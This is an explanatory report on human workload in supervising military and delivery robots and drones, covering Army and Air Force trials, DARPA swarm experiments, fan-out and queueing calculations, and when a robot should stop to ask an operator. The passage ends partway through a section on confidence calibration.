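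The system relied on most of the aircraft having little to do. The pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three circled near stationary targets. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so although the number of pilots fell from four to one, the number of people at the controls fell only from eight to five, or by 38 per cent. McGrogan and Schneider also count a mission intelligence coordinator for each patrol. If every aircraft kept one, the total would fall from 12 to nine, or by a quarter.

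So the Predator system never showed that one person could supervise four aircraft. Most of the watching stayed with the sensor operators.

The squadron's director of operations told Dumboski that the system produced more sorties per pilot and per ground control station, which was a benefit for a force short of both. The test commander said his pilots were impressed with the display and the situation awareness it gave them. Neither the increase in sorties nor the pilots' opinion of the equipment shows how hard the pilots were working.

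### Why the Predator system didn't last

In May 2009 the Air Force was still flying each Predator with its own crew and control station, according to SatNews' *Multiple "Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants"* (2009). General Norton Schwartz, the chief of staff, was still saying he wanted pilots to fly more than one at once. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper, had developed a multi-aircraft control system that found no lasting customer. The official reason is unclear, but McGrogan and Schneider's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology suggests a plausible reason.

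McGrogan and Schneider built a computer model of a Predator pilot's work. Such models score each task on how much it demands of a person's eyes, ears, thought, hands and speech. The software adds up the scores of all the tasks under way at once, plus a penalty when two of them compete for the same ability. They checked the model with serving pilots and set a threshold of 60, above which performance might suffer if the load continued. This score is not comparable to a NASA-TLX score of 60, because the two scales measure different things.

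With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the modelled pilot's workload score stayed below 25 for 91 per cent of the time and never reached the threshold. With four aircraft on quiet missions, it was above the threshold for 21 per cent of the time. When an event needed a response, overlapping tasks and communication regularly pushed the score past 100.

The chance that two or more aircraft will need the pilot at once rises quickly with the number of aircraft. If, for illustration, each aircraft needed the pilot's full attention at random for a fifth of the time, two aircraft would both need it 4 per cent of the time, while at least two out of four would need it 18 per cent of the time. The overlap would probably be greater for several drones watching the same battle, since one enemy move can make all of them busy together.

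Communication is harder to automate than flying. An autopilot can keep a drone circling over a village, but the pilot still has to answer a company commander who wants to know what is visible from it. A pilot whose four drones support four different units may have to follow four conversations.

The thesis uses a model whose results depend on the scores its builders gave to each task. It was published well after the system entered service, so it can't be the reason the Air Force lost interest. It does explain how the 2005 flights could succeed without proving much, since four circling aircraft are close to the easiest case.

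General Atomics has since designed a newer controller to avoid this problem. As GA-ASI's *Multi-Mission Controller (MMC)* describes, one user moves several aircraft to their stations and runs routine surveillance. If one of them has to attack or follow something unpredictable, the user hands it to a full crew at another station. This is sensible, but the full crew has to be free, and it has to learn what is happening before it can decide anything. A crew waiting for a handover also counts as part of the staffing, even if it has nothing to do for the whole shift.

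A later trial, in December 2023, again tested the easy part. A pilot and a sensor operator from Air Force Special Operations Command flew three Reapers for about 30 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They moved the circles the aircraft were flying and made a climb and a descent, while operators at ordinary control stations handled the launches and landings. The trial went further than the Predator system in that a single sensor operator served all three aircraft. But the crew had no attack to carry out, and the magazine gives no workload score.

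### Robotic combat vehicles

The U.S. Army's robotic combat vehicles were armed scouts and escorts that soldiers controlled from inside another vehicle. To test crew arrangements, the Army first had 30 soldiers spend five days in 2019 operating simulated robots in different configurations, as Microwaves & RF's *Army Researchers Study UAV/UGV Use Habits* describes. In the summer of 2020, a platoon-sized unit at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested real vehicles, with crews in modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlling robotic M113s. AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reported mostly positive reviews from officials and sergeants.

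At Fort Carson, Army researchers assessed how crews performed in live-fire gunnery and training exercises, and how much they trusted the team of people and machines (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*). Trust matters because soldiers who distrust a robot will watch it constantly. But measuring trust can't replace measuring workload, because a crew may trust a robot completely and still need all their attention to drive it.

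A second experiment followed in Texas in 2022. According to MilitarySpot's *Soldiers stress test the Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022), the Army described it as its largest ground robotics experiment to date and wanted data and soldiers' opinions to help decide what to buy.

Two years later, in July 2024, a cavalry platoon used two control vehicles to run four robots on reconnaissance and security missions. Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, who headed the Army's armour school, said the platoon turned out to need a third control vehicle (Lacdan, 2024, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*). The unit had three for the same four robots when it went to the National Training Center in September, which lowered the ratio from two robots per control vehicle to one and a third.

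Chalfont explained that the platoon needed the third vehicle to operate effectively and to work across different radio nets. Communication was therefore part of the problem, as in the Predator model, and the robots themselves may not have overloaded the operators. Another officer told Lacdan that the Army had "two Soldiers to one robot" in some cases and was working toward having one soldier control many robots.

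These vehicles were closer to teleoperation than the ones at Fort Knox, so the trials don't show that robots that stop and ask need two people each. The Army halted the programme in 2025, soon after choosing Textron to build the vehicle, and began looking for cheaper machines. Army leaders objected mainly to the price, so the decision is little evidence of whether crews could cope.

### The platoon at Fort Moore

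In September 2023 the US Army set up its first infantry platoon organised around robots, at Fort Moore (now Fort Benning), Georgia. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) lists the platoon's staff more fully than most military sources do.

| Part of the platoon | People | Main machines |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4: leader, sergeant, radio operator who also drives, second driver | Two crewed vehicles |
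| Air section | 5 | A reconnaissance drone, a drone that drops munitions, and single-use attack drones |
| Ground section | 9 | Three armed robots, two robot dogs, two small reconnaissance drones |

Each armed robot, a converted load carrier known as ORIGIN, had a team of two. One person operated the robot, and the other led the team and fired the gun. Each robot dog had one operator, who could also fly the small drones, but only when not using the dog.

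Young and Winstead call this the smallest structure thought to be effective with the equipment available. Soldiers became proficient with all of the equipment in about a week and could fix faults after about two. Manufacturers' representatives and Army technical staff helped them during the first phase of training. A unit without that help might find the machines more demanding.

By its own account, the platoon did well in exercises, where its air section destroyed whole platoons of the opposing force before any soldier fired. Young and Winstead report no workload measurement, but they describe some extra work for people who didn't operate the robots, which a questionnaire given only to the operators would miss. The platoon leader had to coordinate the drones, the ground robots behind them and the infantry behind those. The riflemen often opened fire too early, before the robots had met the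 enemy. Commanders also had to arrange airspace, batteries and radio frequencies so that the machines didn't jam each other.

### The Army's study of September 2026

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory published the results of a more direct test of workload on 30 September 2026. According to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation running a mixed air and ground formation of a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, one of the Army's planned next-generation helicopters, and shared small drones. People controlled the opposing force, so the enemy could adapt. The soldiers developed effective ways to coordinate, and their self-rated workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

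This is better evidence than a commander's impression. Soldiers took part instead of students, they had two weeks instead of 15 minutes, and researchers asked them about workload. The result is also consistent with the machines handling the added difficulty.

The stable ratings also fit several other explanations. Soldiers improve over two weeks, so practice could have hidden the added load if the hardest missions came last. Soldiers may also have examined fewer images or let a robot sit idle when things got busy, which would keep the ratings level but harm the mission. Workload could also have been stable but high. A NASA-TLX score that stays at 75 would be worrying, even though it is as stable as one that stays at 40.

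Military Times doesn't name the workload scale or mention any condition in which the soldiers did the missions without the robots, or with robots they had to steer. Without such a comparison, the study can show that the workload was bearable in this formation, but not that autonomy reduced it. A simulation can include a comparison of this kind, as *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (2025) did. The experiment used three-car convoys, gave drivers and lookouts separate roles, and varied how much help drivers got from automation, with manual driving as one of the conditions.

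Thirteen people is also a small sample for showing that nothing changed. If each soldier's rating typically varied by 15 points between missions for unrelated reasons, a study this size would have a good chance of detecting an average rise only if it was about 12 points or more. Soldiers in one formation affect each other's work, so their 13 ratings provide less evidence than 13 independent ones would.

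The crew size matters as much as the ratings. If all 13 soldiers worked at the same time, the formation had more than three soldiers for each of its four main vehicles. That may be a good way to fight, but it is far from one person supervising several robots.

### Breaching with robots

US brigades have begun using machines to clear paths through mines and wire under fire, one of the most dangerous jobs in land warfare. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division practiced this in an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) describes five waves of five small drones, some carrying explosives and others dropping smoke. Two ground robots then brought up charges to blow open the obstacle.

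Each drone had its own operator. In a separate exercise, the brigade tried giving one soldier three drones, which its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said "didn't work that well." One of the brigade's companies later flew three to five drones per operator in Montana with fewer problems, using software that coordinates the drones as a swarm. Bell wants one soldier to control 15 to 30 drones.

Bell didn't say whether the operators were overloaded or the software and radios failed. But it is hard for one operator to handle several attack drones. A Predator can circle for hours without needing anyone, while a small attack drone makes a short flight that ends in a decision about what to hit. A commander who sends five together wants them to arrive together. Software can fly all five, but if a person must approve each target, that person has to judge five pictures in quick succession.

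The exercise mainly reduced danger. The infantry waited in reserve while the machines went forward, which was Bell's aim, and it would have been a success even if every operator had been working at full capacity. A robot can take a soldier out of the minefield and still leave someone with more work than before, but reports of such exercises easily conflate reduced danger with reduced workload.

In another breaching trial, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, soldiers planned routes for small drones. The trial also included autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, mine detectors and a turret for shooting down drones, which needed a person's authorisation to fire, according to Military Times. A unit with this mix could receive requests from several kinds of machine at once. In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build breaching prototypes that soldiers can control from beyond line of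 sight, and it plans an assessment early in 2027.

### Pilots who direct other aircraft

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets, known as collaborative combat aircraft, from their own cockpits. In early planning, it assumed two for each fighter. General Atomics and Anduril each flew a prototype in 2025. That October, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone used in place of the new aircraft. The companies involved announced the demonstration the following month.

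The demonstration showed that the radios and software could carry a pilot's orders, but not how giving those orders would affect the pilot's workload in combat. A fighter pilot can't stop the aircraft to think and, much like the gunner in Joyner's experiment, has to look at a screen while doing an already demanding job.

The Army looked at a similar problem earlier with attack helicopters. Durbin and Hicks's *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment For Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* assessed whether the workload was tolerable for ten Apache pilots who also used a drone during simulated missions. That is the right question for an army willing to accept busier pilots in return for the drone's extra reach, but a tolerable workload can still be higher than it was without the drone.

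The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition in January 2026 with up to $100 million in prizes. The aim is for a commander to state in plain language what a group of drones should achieve and under what limits, and for software to turn that into instructions for each vehicle.

Giving orders in plain language could save a lot of work. Saying "watch the bridge until noon" is quicker than setting a route for each of six drones. It would save less work at decision points, where someone still has to look at an image and judge it. It may also add a check, because the commander needs to know that the software interpreted the order correctly before six drones set off.

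The competition describes what the Pentagon would like to have, so it isn't evidence that anyone's workload has fallen. The same is true of much of what is written about these products. ExecutiveGov reported that the Army Research Laboratory had shown technologies in August 2026 that were "designed to reduce soldier workload", including software for directing robots in ordinary language. An interview with BAE Systems in Breaking Defense describes automation meant to take some of the "cognitive burden" off helicopter pilots who command drones. Both phrases state a purpose, so to judge whether workload fell, a reader would still need to know who used the system, what they used before, and what score changed.

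### Everyone else who works on the machine

A measured drop in one operator's workload may not mean less work for the unit. Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, then head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told reporters in 2023 that it took over 150 people to maintain a single Reaper drone orbit, or continuous patrol, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Suppose it takes five people to fill one seat around the clock, allowing for leave and days off. Three orbits with ordinary crews have six seats at the controls. If one crew of two could fly all three, as in the half-hour test, the Air Force would save four seats, or 20 people. That is about 4 per cent of the total of at least 450 people. Most of the other work, such as repairing the aircraft and studying the video, would remain. The saving could still be worthwhile because pilots take a long time to train.

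These numbers are partly due to the aircraft's long endurance. A lieutenant colonel retraining to fly Predators told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a remotely piloted aircraft "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie", because fresh crews can keep taking over until the fuel runs out. The comparison would be more favorable to the drone if staffing were measured per hour of surveillance.

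Small drones shift the extra work onto soldiers, who may have to build and carry them. Bell's brigade built its own attack drones and could make what he called a decent number in a week, but he estimated that it needed 1,000 a week and didn't have the people to make them. DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which a lieutenant whose platoon had lost most of its armoured vehicles used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing his remaining soldiers. *WSJ: Exercises reveal US problems with combat drones*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti, reports that one of the drone kits in the exercise weighed about 13.6 kilograms, and that soldiers left batteries and cases behind so that they could reach their observation posts. Carrying fewer batteries also reduces how long they can fly the drones.

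## How many robots can one person supervise when each may stop and ask?

One person can usually supervise fewer than ten robots if each needs a decision every few minutes. In military exercises, a single trained commander has directed about a hundred robots, some of them simulated, but rarely had to make a decision about an individual robot. The number depends mainly on how often each robot needs a decision and how long each decision takes.

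### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working at an acceptable level. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calculates it from two properties of a single robot. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore the robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best performance.

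Suppose an operator has just finished dealing with one robot. That robot will run without help for its neglect time, during which the operator can deal with others, one after another. The number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first robot gives the formula:

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If each robot runs alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can help nine others before the first needs help again, so one person can supervise ten robots (a fan-out of ten).

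Crandall and colleagues extend this to mixed teams. They call a team feasible if each robot can run alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose a drone that can run alone for 60 seconds joins three of the ground robots described above. The ground robots need 90 seconds of attention in total, so the team fails the test. The test is stricter than necessary, because the operator could still manage by returning to the drone after every second ground robot.

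According to the formula, doubling the neglect time helps as much as halving the interaction time, and either change would raise the fan-out in the example from 10 to 19. But better software often removes the easy requests first. Suppose half the requests are easy and take 10 seconds, and the other half take 50, for an average of 30. If an upgrade removes all the easy ones, each robot runs for 540 seconds between requests, but each request takes 50 seconds. The robots ask half as often, yet the fan-out rises only from 10 to 11.8.

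### Early measurements

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. They expected that adding robots would improve results until the person had no attention left, and that results would then plateau. They sketched this plateau but did not measure it, because that would have taken many runs with each number of robots. Instead, they gave each participant 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and measured how many were active on average.

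Their first volunteers often didn't try very hard, so Olsen and Wood held eight-person races with cash prizes. They used three kinds of robot and varied how much of the maze was filled with obstacles.

| Robot | Average number active, 35% obstacles | Average number active, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles and keeps trying | 2.94 | 3.36 |
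| Plans a path around obstacles it can see | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Robot speed and display resolution also had large effects on fan-out. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robot, its fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, meaning participants couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. A lower-resolution display, which forced people to scroll around the maze, cut the fan-out of the path-planning robot from 5.11 to 3.97.

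Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck or reached its goal. The measured times were much too long, because participants redirected robots before they got into trouble and gave short, easy goals to robots they didn't trust with longer ones. A soldier who distrusts the robots will likewise supervise fewer of them than the software would allow.

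*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes other researchers' simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles. The upper figures are the highest results from particular simulations, not general limits on human ability. A person who can supervise 12 aircraft on quiet routes may struggle with two robots in a cluttered town.

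### When several robots ask at once

With ten robots in the example, the operator would be busy for all 300 seconds of every 300-second cycle. In experiments, operators' performance has dropped when they were busy 70 per cent of the time. The formula also assumes that the robots take turns asking for help. In practice they don't, so sometimes robots have to wait, and at other times the operator is idle.

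The table below illustrates how long robots might wait, based on a standard queueing calculation rather than an experiment. The times still average 270 and 30 seconds, but both vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. One person answers the requests in order, and each robot stands still until it has its answer.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait before the operator responds | Average number of robots moving |
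|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 16 seconds | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 29 seconds | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 61 seconds | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 159 seconds | 8.8 |

With ten robots, 78 per cent of requests arrive while the operator is dealing with another. Adding five more robots keeps only about one more moving, because the operator can't answer requests fast enough to keep more than nine moving on average. Keeping the operator busy less than 70 per cent of the time would limit the team to seven robots, three fewer than the simple formula gives.

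Seven robots may be too many, depending on how long they can safely wait and what else the operator has to do. Two of these robots would take up about 20 per cent of an operator's time, so a gunner who can spare only a quarter of theirs could supervise both.

The calculation also assumes that the robots ask independently of each other. Robots that drive into the same ambush would ask at about the same time, so they would wait longer than the times in the table, even if the average number of requests stayed the same.

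### Waiting that the operator doesn't notice

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time here has two parts: the time a robot spends in a queue while the operator is busy with another, and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell also measured how long a robot waits while the operator works on its problem, but they count that as part of the interaction time.

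In the illustration, five robots wait 16 seconds on average, so the new formula gives a fan-out of 6.9. With ten robots and a 61-second wait, it gives 4.0. The fan-out changes because robots wait longer when there are more of them. The number of robots and the fan-out roughly match at six robots, where the wait is 22 seconds and the formula gives 6.2.

Six robots is probably too low an estimate when robots wait only because the operator is helping another one. The formula counts every second of waiting as a second of the operator's time, but it has already counted the time spent helping the other robot. Adding the wait makes more sense when the operator is idle and hasn't noticed a problem, because that time is lost.

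Most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment was caused by problems that operators hadn't noticed. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. They each flew two 30-minute missions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. They were split into four groups of three, each with a different kind of support. One group had a table of the schedule, another had a graphical timeline, and a third had a timeline with suggested changes. The fourth used management by exception, in which an aircraft armed or fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

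Cummings and Mitchell found that aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in queues, 82 seconds while operators worked on a problem, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't realised they needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier mission and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the waiting lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one operator can control, by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version of the display. The smallest reduction was under management by exception, which should leave the operator with little to do.

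The suggested changes seem to have made things worse in the harder mission. Participants kept adjusting the schedule to avoid busy periods the software predicted, and neglected aircraft that needed attention at that moment. Only three people used each version, so this could partly reflect who happened to be in each group. It is still a plausible warning for designers, because operators have to spend time reading and considering advice on how to reduce their workload.

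A robot that stops and sounds an alert should cause fewer of these unnoticed waits, though the alert has to be hard to miss when several robots need a decision at once. As with missed targets, the robot sends no alert if its software doesn't detect the problem, for example that the robot is on the wrong road.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tried much larger groups of robots in mock towns at Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of one team's two commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commanders normally took turns being in charge.

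The team used small drones and ground robots that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. On the main days of data collection, it had 81 to 93 real vehicles available, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that appeared on the commander's display in the same way. The robots searched for printed tags that represented civilians, enemies, explosives and useful information. Some tags had radio beacons that could disable a robot that came too close.

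The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and couldn't see the real robots. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases, which the commander could start with a few button presses. The commander could also choose from preset group tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software usually picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own path. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams, who led the workload research, compares the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes small changes to it.

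The robots also handled many problems by themselves. A drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly home. A robot hit by a simulated enemy either returned to the launch area or drove to a "medic", a beacon that put it back in action. If other vehicles blocked its way, a robot tried to find another route, and the commander stepped in only if it stayed stuck.

Unlike robots that stop and ask, these didn't need the commander to judge whether a blurry picture showed an enemy. When a robot saw a tag, software looked it up in a table and triggered the appropriate response. If 100 robots did stop and ask, each needing a 30-second decision after an average of 270 seconds alone, they would create enough work to keep ten people busy all the time. For one person to handle them and stay below 70 per cent busy, each robot could ask only about once every 71 minutes.

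The figure of 100 also needs qualification. On 16 November, a single commander had 91 real vehicles ready and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The commander later used 103 different vehicles, but only after 30 simulated ones had joined. The team's largest group of real vehicles was 140, on 18 November, when both commanders worked together and sent out 110 vehicles, including simulated ones. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024) reports up to 250 vehicles deployed at once, well above anything in the workload data.

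### How often the commanders were overloaded

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded their heartbeat, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. An algorithm used these signals to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Adams and colleagues counted an estimate of 60 or more as overload. As with the Predator model, this number isn't comparable to a NASA-TLX score.

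Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that the workload estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently", but in their introduction they report that only 3.2 per cent of estimates were in the overload range. The two statements are compatible because the commanders' workload crossed the threshold many times but usually fell back below it quickly. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours, spread over eight of the 12 shifts.

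Overload estimates made up 3.1 per cent of the total, not the published 3.2 per cent, which seems to come from dividing the 377 overload estimates by the 11,804 normal ones. But a low average can hide bad periods. On 16 November, when a large group of official visitors came to watch, 16 per cent of estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload.

In the interview, Adams describes spells of high workload lasting three to five minutes. The two longest in the paper lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and 3 minutes 35 seconds, though others were much shorter. A few minutes of overload may be harmless when a drone is photographing a wall, but could matter a great deal if a robot requests permission to fire during that time. Operators are probably most likely to be overloaded when the robots have encountered something unexpected.

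### What caused the overload

The longest spell came on 17 November, when gusts reached 28 miles per hour and the radio network kept failing. The commander had only 30 vehicles, all simulated, and was trying to issue tactics through a system that wasn't working properly. The second-longest came the day before, when the same commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many had been hit and which drones needed new batteries.

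The highest share of overload in any shift, 9.5 per cent, came on 11 November, when rain had forced the team into a hotel conference room and the other commander directed only simulated vehicles. Wind, visitors and the risk of a real crash cannot explain that result.

Commanders also had more to do when they prepared tactics by hand, especially if they had to choose individual vehicles. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose. The software sometimes mixed real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew standing nearby. But Adams says that launching a prepared plan, which could send out dozens of vehicles, barely changed the commanders' workload.

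Faults and exceptions therefore seem to have mattered more than the number of robots. This fits the fan-out formula, in which a robot that needs no attention adds no work. But a larger group will usually have more faults, and the commander has to find the few robots with problems among those working normally. *Multi-Agent Autonomy (2021)* describes this for one team in a DARPA underground search competition that allowed each team one human supervisor. The team had designed its robots to need very little human input, but its supervisor found that they sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface.

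### How much the Fort Campbell result can show

Only two people commanded the robots, and both had helped develop the system. They had worked on the project for four years and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. A soldier with a week of training might take longer to diagnose a fault, or fail to recognise it. The threats were also simulated, so the commanders didn't have to worry about killing the wrong person.

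The workload estimates also have gaps. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed average from an earlier model for visual workload. That average couldn't reflect any added difficulty in finding the right robot on a crowded display. The noise meter failed in every shift, so they replaced missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress, however, seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload, which would make the commanders look more overloaded than they were.

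The commanders reported less workload than the algorithm estimated, with an average rating of 33 out of 100 compared with an average estimate of 47. But they gave ratings only about every ten minutes, and on 17 November the team missed the only rating due when estimated workload was high. The ratings and estimates also use different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show which is right.

The commander was the only person directing the robots through the interface, but was part of a much larger team. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the software that passed commands to the robots, and walked through the launch area to revive drones. A team member also told the commander which plans and tactics to use.

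Another OFFSET team divided the work more explicitly. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation (2023)* lists five roles: a commander who follows the situation, an operator who turns the plan into tactics, a "health engineer" who monitors the network and individual robots, a field operations officer, and field support staff. The operator could ask the health engineer to investigate errors or to command a single robot. This relieves the operator of much of the work that overloaded the Fort Campbell commanders, but a fair count of people per robot must then include the health engineer.

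### When the number of robots changes

The number of active robots at Fort Campbell rose and fell as drones launched, ran low on power or met a simulated enemy. An operator's workload may lag behind those changes. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7.

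In the first of two studies, the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Compared with seeing the same number twice in a row, participants generally rated their workload the same or higher after a small decrease, and the same or lower after a small increase. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people still feel the effort of following a larger group after it shrinks, and that gradual growth helps them adjust to following a larger one.

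The second study found the same pattern for changes of four drones, although decreases had a weaker effect. The pattern disappeared for changes of eight or more. Hunt and colleagues think a big change shocks people into starting afresh, and they count this as support for their third hypothesis. But their original wording of that hypothesis predicted the opposite result, with larger jumps pushing ratings further from normal.

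Participants made more mistakes after the number of drones rose by eight and fewer after it fell by eight, although their workload ratings showed no clear pattern.

The evidence is still weak. Hunt and colleagues report averages and standard errors but no significance tests, and people may have chosen ratings close to their previous ones. Spotting a missing drone in a seven-second clip is also very different from commanding a mission. But if the effect is real, taking one or two robots away from an overloaded operator may not relieve them immediately. Handing over half the group might, but the person who receives those robots would face a sudden increase in workload.

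### Several people sharing many aircraft

Civil drone companies have a commercial reason to use fewer people per aircraft. Adams says that delivery companies would like one person to be responsible for a hundred or more drones, but that US rules required specific approval for one person to monitor several at once. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight that would shift some responsibility from the individual pilot to the company.

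NASA and its industry partners have also studied m:N operations, in which m operators share a larger number of aircraft, N. Any free operator can then help an aircraft that needs it. In the earlier illustration, robots waited an average of 16 seconds when each operator had five. If two operators shared all ten robots, the average wait would fall to about 6 seconds, and each operator would still be busy a little under half the time.

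With sharing, as with General Atomics' handovers, the new operator first has to learn what is happening. If that added about six seconds to each request, a shared robot would stand still for as long as one with its own operator, and both operators would be busier. Sharing therefore suits requests that a new operator can understand quickly, such as whether a drone can land in a garden where someone has parked a car. It suits a military robot less well if the decision depends on what happened in the street ten minutes earlier.

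Delivery drones can also cope with a slow answer more easily than military robots, since they can often turn back or land. They fly known routes, and nobody is trying to deceive or destroy them. But a thunderstorm can make many of them request help at once, so a company that based its ratio of operators to aircraft on the number of requests on a calm day would have too few operators in a storm.

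## When should a robot stop and ask, and what should it show?

A robot should usually ask when a person's answer is likely to help more than the delay and the demand on the operator's time will hurt. Some decisions, such as whether to attack, have to go to a person even if asking doesn't help. The request should show what each choice would lead to. In experiments, this has helped people choose better, mostly without adding much to their workload.

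### Fixed points and uncertain robots

Designers can set decision points before a mission, such as at a boundary, at the start of a new phase, or before any use of a weapon. Alternatively, the robot can stop whenever its software has low confidence in its next action.

Fixed stopping points are predictable. An operator who knows that a robot will reach the river in ten minutes can finish something else first, and a commander can check in advance which decisions people will make. The robot also doesn't have to detect a problem in order to stop. But it will stop at a ford that is obviously passable, and drive onto a bridge that has become unsafe since the route was planned if no stop was set there.

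*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a river-rescue drone system whose vision software gives each possible victim a confidence score. If the score passes a threshold, the drone starts tracking the person and alerts the other drones. A drone with fewer permissions must ask for confirmation before it starts tracking. The operator can also withdraw permissions during a mission, for example in weather that the software hasn't been trained for.

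In one version, the drone starts tracking and asks for confirmation at the same time. It can do this because tracking the wrong object for a minute does little harm and is easy to undo. A military robot could likewise keep a possible enemy vehicle in view while it waits for an answer, but this reasoning doesn't extend to firing, because a shot can't be undone.

The Fort Knox vehicles combined the two approaches. They always stopped for a possible target, but what counted as a possible target depended on their software.

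### When an answer is worth the delay

Asking pays when the expected loss it avoids is greater than the cost of the operator's attention and the delay. The expected loss avoided is the reduction in the chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of that mistake:

Ask if (error rate alone − error rate with help) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Suppose a supply robot reaches a damaged bridge and has to choose between crossing and taking another route. A wrong choice delays it by 60 minutes. The robot chooses wrongly 20 per cent of the time alone and 5 per cent with an operator's help, so help saves an average of 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes. If asking takes 5 minutes, the robot should ask. If the operator is busy with other robots and asking takes 11 minutes, it should decide alone.

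| What the robot does | Average loss from mistakes | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 12 minutes | 0 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Asks when the operator is free | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Asks when the operator is busy | 3 minutes | 11 minutes | 14 minutes |

The same calculation gives a confidence threshold for asking. When the operator is free, the robot should ask if its confidence that it is right is below about 87 per cent. When the operator is busy, it should ask only if its confidence is below about 77 per cent. A robot with a single fixed threshold will therefore ask too often at busy times or too rarely at quiet ones.

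Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, applied similar reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program estimated whether a user wanted help with a calendar entry, then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on the expected benefit of each.

Minutes are a convenient unit for a supply run, but using them involves an unstated judgement about whose time matters. Two minutes of an operator's attention may matter very little in a quiet control room but a great deal if the operator is also a gunner looking for the enemy. The rule also requires measured error rates. A developer can test the robot to estimate how often it is wrong when it acts alone, but the error rate with help depends on how tired the operator is and how good the picture is.

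### When the robot's confidence is wrong

A robot's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the robot is right. When it reports 90 per cent confidence, for example, it should be right about 90 per cent of the time.

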